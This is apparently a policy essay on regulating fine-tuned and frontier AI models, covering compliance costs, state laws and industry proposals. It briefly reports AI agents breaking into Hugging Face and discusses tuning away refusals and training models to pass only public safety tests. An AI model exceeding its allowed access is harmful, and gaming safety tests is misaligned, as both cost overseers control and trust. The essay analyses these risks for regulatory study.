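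Hacker and Holweg would keep the EU's compute threshold but add "consequence scanning", in which a tuner thinks through what could go wrong and how badly. If this showed a major risk, the tuner would count as a provider however little compute it had used. Tuning on well-chosen industrial data would normally pass, while tuning on hate speech would not. The same test could cover changes that need no training, such as connecting a model to the files of a nuclear regulator.

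This would be cheap, and a company could do it before tuning, but it works only for dangers that somebody can foresee. Hacker and Holweg themselves warn that a little tuning can change a model's behaviour unexpectedly, and in experiments some of the data that caused such changes looked harmless. A malicious tuner could also lie and write down that he had found no risks.

### Measuring the effect instead

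A law could base a tuner's duties on how much the model changed rather than how much work the tuner did. Someone would then have to choose what to compare, test the model before and after tuning, and decide how much change would trigger the duties.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two ways of comparing them. One gives each model a score in several broad areas of ability and adds up the differences. The other asks both models the same questions and measures how often they agree, after allowing for chance:

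similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 85% of the questions and would agree on 40% by chance, their similarity is (0.85 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 0.75. Two models that behave identically would score 1.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the broad scores, because the AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its range of abilities. That makes sense for deciding whether a model is new, which was their question. It is less useful for finding dangerous ones, as some invented scores show:

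| Model | Scores in four areas | Sum of the differences | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5, 4, 4, 3 | | |
| Slightly better at everything | 5.5, 4.5, 4.5, 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Much better in one area | 5, 4, 4, 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Same abilities, refusals removed | 5, 4, 4, 3 | 0 | 0 |

A small general improvement and a large jump in one area can give the same sum. Using the largest difference instead would distinguish them. Neither measure detects the missing refusals, because the model's capabilities have not changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding scores for how a model tends to behave, but leave that for later work.

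A much simpler test would be enough for refusals. Suppose Birch's original model refuses 480 of 500 harmful requests and Elm's version refuses 310. Elm could discover this by running the requests on both models, and a law could then require it to restore the refusals or limit who can use its version. If the requests were public, a dishonest tuner could train the model to refuse those 500 and no others, so the regulator would need to keep some secret. Testing for new abilities in biology or hacking would cost more and require experts whom Elm does not have.

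Any test of the tuning's effect also has to come after the tuning, so a company cannot know whether the law covers it until it has run the test. A workable rule would therefore have to require many tuners to run a short test to find the few who need stricter duties. Legislators could limit this requirement to people who publish or sell a modified version of a regulated model, and make the original developer supply most of the test questions. The requirement would cover Elm, but not a student who tunes a small model at home.

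Regulators may be able to reduce how much testing tuners must do. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose applying the most common tuning methods in different amounts to several models and measuring how much each model changes. Researchers could also measure changes in refusals. If something easy to record, such as the amount and variety of data or the size of the change to the weights, predicted the results well, most tuners could look up whether they needed to test. Nobody has yet shown that such a predictor exists, and because adding a skill is much harder than removing one, the relationship would probably differ between the two.

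## What the rules cost and whom they favour

Even a short safety test would take some of Elm's time, and a company of twelve people has little to spare. Supporters and opponents of frontier regulation both say they want to protect small companies and innovation.

Supporters of rules on the largest developers point out that such rules leave nearly everyone else alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, summarise a similar argument that model-based rules put the burden on developers and leave users free to adopt AI as they like. The number of businesses covered can greatly affect the total cost. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), a study for the American Enterprise Institute, reports that economists working for the state of California expected its rules on automated decisions to cost each business only about $22,000 to $33,000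 in the first year. The total came to $835 million because the rules covered so many businesses. Ten frontier developers would each have to spend more than $80 million to reach that total.

Opponents reply that rules on a few companies can still hurt their future rivals. Some compliance work costs about the same whatever a company's size, so it is hardest on the smallest companies covered. The largest developers already employ lawyers and safety researchers, and if they help write the rules, they may make their own existing practices compulsory. Economists call this regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Open-weight developers also worry about being required to monitor or withdraw a model, which they cannot do once others have downloaded it.

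Both sides could be right, because a law could spare Elm completely and still make it harder for Birch, the start-up, to grow into a competitor to Alder.

### The agreement of summer 2026

In June and July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called publicly for regulation of the most advanced models. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) compares their plans. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, but they disagreed about who should have the final say. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block a release, like the one that regulates aviation. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred an American-led international body that would certify companies and countries.

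The plan that won the most praise was *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. It proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. AI companies would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as "Frontier-class", whether open or closed, American or foreign. Developers would at first volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Start-ups and universities with less capable models would be exempt.

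Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*).

The exemption would protect Elm if its model fell short of the benchmarks, but it would do less for a company that was catching up. If Birch's next model reached the required scores, a body that Alder helped to fund would decide whether Birch could sell it. Alder could wait 30 days fairly comfortably because it has other products to sell, whereas Birch might have no other source of income. Hassabis also writes that being designated a frontier laboratory "would carry significant prestige", which could steer customers away from companies without the title.

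Critics of FINRA mostly complain that it is too lenient. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, who said that some large brokerages find an occasional fine cheaper than complying. SLCG, a consultancy, found that FINRA labelled no brokerages "restricted" in the first year it could apply that label to high-risk firms, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. This is evidence that a regulator can go easy on the firms that fund it, but not that it will shut out newcomers. An industry body for AI could favour its founders and shut out newcomers if it wrote tests that its founders already passed.

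David Sacks, the former White House adviser who criticised Anthropic's compute threshold, thought in July that Hassabis's idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation. In August he accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture. He said a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the state offices that license American drivers, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval. These positions are hard to reconcile if capture is the main concern, because the leading companies would pay for the body Sacks preferred.

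Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or training costs. This is a good answer for start-ups but a weaker one for mid-sized rivals. The revenue threshold in the framework Anthropic published in June is only $500 million a year, while by August the company's own revenue was running at $65 billion a year. A competitor earning $600 million would have the same basic duties as a company with more than 100 times its revenue. The FRONTIER Act handles this better because it reserves its heaviest duties for a higher tier.

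The leaders agreed much less about open weights. On 24 July Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI behind a letter supporting open models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Huang argued that open models give American developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools. Four days later Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that wide access to powerful AI guards against control by a few companies and governments.

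The programmer Simon Willison noticed that Anthropic had not signed the letter. Anthropic said in a statement that it had never sought a ban on open-weight models, though Amodei did want mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation. Such testing could keep open models off the market, depending on the test. If a model had to be safe even after strangers fine-tuned it to stop refusing requests, a closed model could pass with safeguards that would not be enough for an open one. The difference in risk might justify this, but the rule would still favour companies that sell closed models.

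### Rules that nobody outside can read

The Trump administration's voluntary review process gave smaller companies a more immediate reason to worry. On 4 August officials presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies at the White House, but did not publish it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the process appeared to leave out open-weight models.

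This could help open-weight developers, since they would face fewer obstacles while catching up. It could also hurt them if customers preferred closed models that the government had reviewed. A hospital choosing between two models might pay more for the reviewed one, partly because that choice would be easier to defend if something went wrong. Even companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

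Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation, as expecting the process to become "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. Secrecy favours companies with access to officials, whatever the rules require, because a start-up cannot prepare for a threshold it has never seen and is less likely to get an official to explain it.

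### Estimates of the cost of compliance

The most detailed estimate of the cost of complying with European model rules comes from the *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a non-profit organisation. The organisation priced the European Parliament's draft duties for foundation models, which it considered the strictest version then under negotiation. It assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for at least three months to evaluate each model, at San Francisco salaries. It added €360,000 for documentation and quality management, and the cost of an outside evaluation, which it estimated partly from interviews and prices in other regulated industries.

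| Training compute | Investment needed to build the model | Cost of compliance | Compliance as a share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | €61 million | About €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | €234 million | About €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4, about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | €457 million | About €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | €1,993 million | About €1.4 million | 0.07% |

Between the smallest and largest models, investment rises about 33-fold but compliance costs rise only about 70%. Compliance costs are a small share of investment in every row, but that share is almost 20 times as large for the smallest model as for the largest. This supports the claim that fixed costs favour large companies, even though The Future Society wanted stricter rules and published the estimate to show that developers could afford them.

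Compliance would be a larger share of investment for a developer that rented its chips, because the investment figures include buying them. The European Commission puts the cost of training a model at the 10²⁵ threshold at tens of millions of euros. If a developer spent €30 million, €1 million of compliance would add about 3%. The compliance estimate also leaves out some of what the final law requires, such as reporting incidents and protecting model weights from theft. But leading developers already do much of the compliance work, so only part of the cost would be new.

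*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats a much higher estimate, that the AI Act could add as much as 17% to development costs, and another of up to €400,000 for some systems and models. Both figures are second-hand and appear to come from studies of the Act's 2021 draft. That draft regulated high-risk uses and had no separate duties for foundation models, so the figures are a poor guide to what Alder would pay.

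American estimates of compliance work are usually in hours. In 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers of advanced models report to it every quarter, under President Biden's executive order. The bureau expected this to take a total of 5,000 hours a year for at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each for the full 15. Three trade groups said this was far too low, and the head of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year.

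Rinehart asked three AI chatbots to estimate the first year's work under the same rule. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. He used a similar method for New York's RAISE bill in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025). The models' estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours for each later year.

The chatbots' estimates for one reporting rule differed by a factor of four, which suggests that they were largely guessing. Rinehart thinks their answers show that officials underestimate costs, but nobody compared either set of figures with the hours companies actually spent. Official estimates are unreliable too. He cites a review by the Government Accountability Office, a federal watchdog, which found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

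Even the highest of these figures is small for a covered company. At $395 an hour, the highest rate in Rinehart's first study, 2,810 hours would cost about $1.1 million.

| Estimate | Who produced it | Highest yearly cost at $395 an hour | Share of $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed federal reporting rule, 333 hours | Bureau of Industry and Security | $130,000 | 0.03% |
| The same rule, 280 to 1,140 hours | Rinehart, using chatbots | $450,000 | 0.09% |
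| RAISE bill of June 2025, 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year | Rinehart, using chatbots | $1.1 million | 0.2% |

A company must have at least $500 million in revenue to owe the main duties in California, New York or Illinois. At its August rate, Anthropic would take in $1.1 million of revenue in about nine minutes. Birch has no revenue, but even if it owed every duty in the RAISE bill, $1.1 million would be only 0.2% of the $600 million it spends each year.

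These figures don't cover the cost of the laws now in force. Rinehart described a version of the RAISE bill that included audits and a ban on deploying unreasonably risky models. The final law has neither, but it adds fees. Illinois's audits do not start until 2028, so nobody yet knows what developers will pay for them. The Future Society's allowance of about €410,000 for outside evaluation of the largest models gives a rough idea, though evaluating a model differs from auditing a company.

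AI may make some of the paperwork cheaper. *Automated Compliance* (2026) suggests that legislators could write rules that take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work, which would also reduce the advantage of large companies. This approach would suit documentation and routine reports. It would be risky for safety standards, because a model could become dangerous before the paperwork became cheap. It also would not help a company that had to wait for permission to sell its product.

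### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The closest natural experiment is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Economists have compared companies before and after that date, and European companies with companies elsewhere.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States. After GDPR took effect, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average deal raised 39.6% less. The study covered only the first few months. If some investors moved their money from Europe to America, the comparison exaggerates the total loss, because it counts the same money as a fall in the EU and a rise in the United States.

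The effect on apps was larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and found that GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many of the apps that left had few users, which limited the loss to the public. The fall in new apps probably mattered more, because nobody can tell in advance which will become popular.

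In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked how more than 27,000 websites used outside suppliers of services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, the websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17%. The overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, although they lasted longer among advertising suppliers.

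The first two studies are a poor guide to laws on frontier models, because the GDPR covers almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, including very small ones, while California's SB 53 exempts nearly all of those organisations. The studies are better evidence about the cost of broad coverage, so they should concern supporters of use-based rules at least as much as supporters of rules on the largest developers.

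The study of websites may be more relevant, because the websites were responsible for how their suppliers handled data, and keeping a well-known supplier was probably the safest choice. Companies that build on foundation models could behave similarly. If the law held the hospital or its software supplier responsible for the model inside the product, Alder's audited model would look safer than an unaudited one from a start-up, even though the start-up was exempt. An optional audit or a simplified assessment for exempt developers could reduce this problem, but the start-up would then have to pay for some of the work the exemption was meant to spare it.

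### Delays, withdrawals and predictions

The clearest documented delays in the United States came from the federal government's interventions in June 2026, not from frontier laws. The export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, hoping to avoid similar treatment, and released it to the public in July.

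These delays probably cost far more than any of the estimates for paperwork. In May, Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year, or about $2.3 billion every 18 days. Most customers could keep using its other models during the freeze, so it lost much less than that. But if it lost only 5% of that revenue, the freeze cost it about $115 million, or 100 times the highest estimate for the RAISE bill. A law's power to delay a release therefore matters much more to a developer than the number of reports it requires.

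Companies also delay work voluntarily. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. Requiring the same pause by regulation would have added little to OpenAI's burden, but it could have placed a large one on a competitor whose models had caused no such incident.

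The best-known cases of companies withholding AI products in Europe mostly involve data protection. Italy's privacy regulator led OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT there for about four weeks in 2023. In 2024 Meta kept new Llama models that could process images out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation, but its main dispute with regulators was over using Europeans' data for training. These cases show that companies will withhold products when they are unsure what the law allows, but not that the AI Act's duties for models had that effect, since those duties had not yet begun.

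There is no well-documented case of a developer staying below a compute threshold, or moving, to escape one of these laws. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, but OpenAI had good commercial reasons for that. *Red Teaming AI Policy* argues that high compliance costs and heavy fines encourage companies to look for lawful ways around the AI Act. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that any company has done so. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept releasing leading models from California since SB 53 took effect, but this is weak evidence that such laws don't drive developers away, because SB 53 mostly requires what the two companies were already doing.

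Opponents of New York's RAISE Act made stronger predictions before legislators amended it. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology trade association CCIA, predicted that the bill would force many open-model projects to close or leave the state. It argued that developers would face lawsuits over uses they could not see or control. This was a reasonable concern about the original bill, but it applies much less to the final law, which does not ban risky releases. CCIA also objected that both states focused on large developers when small ones could build equally risky models. Covering small developers would answer that objection, but it would extend the costs CCIA worried about to many more companies.

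The AI Alliance, which supports open AI development, predicted that foreign developers would gain an advantage because they would fall outside New York's bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the enacted law covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated in the state, so foreign developers are not automatically exempt. Enforcement is a bigger problem, because New York could fine a foreign company with an office in Manhattan but would struggle to collect from one that only posted weights on the internet. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the best American ones, so an American developer such as Birch already has competitors of this kind. If strict duties made Birch stop publishing weights, some of its users would probably download a Chinese model instead.

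### Three states and one set of files

Before the amendments, CCIA warned that companies would face a "medley of compliance burdens" because California's and New York's rules differed so much. New York defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, while California's threshold was more than 50. The fines and reporting deadlines differed too.

The amendments removed or reduced most of these differences, though New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Morrison Foerster expects the amendments to make compliance easier for large developers that operate in several states. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls them a "remarkably rapid" example of the Sacramento Effect, in which other states copy California's rules.

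A developer can handle many of the remaining differences by following the strictest rule everywhere. If Alder reports every serious incident within 72 hours, it will also meet California's deadline. It can also publish one safety framework for all three states. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) says large developers must send summaries of internal risks every three months. That could mean twelve filings a year, but Alder can reuse most of the content, so it would need far fewer than twelve separate risk assessments. KPMG adds that the state laws let developers follow a federal rule on incident reporting instead, if the federal rule is at least as strict.

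Supervision fees are harder to combine across states. New York and Illinois each charge large developers a share of the cost of supervising them, so a law that covers fewer companies can cost each of them more. If a state office spent $5 million a year and divided the bill equally among five developers, each would pay $1 million, about as much as the highest estimate for complying with the RAISE bill. A second state with a similar office would add another $1 million, even if its rules were identical.

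OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would end this duplication by writing much of the three state laws into federal law and barring the states from regulating the same matters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the company calls this "reverse federalism". The change would save large developers some fees and filings but save Elm almost nothing, because none of the three laws requires anything of it.
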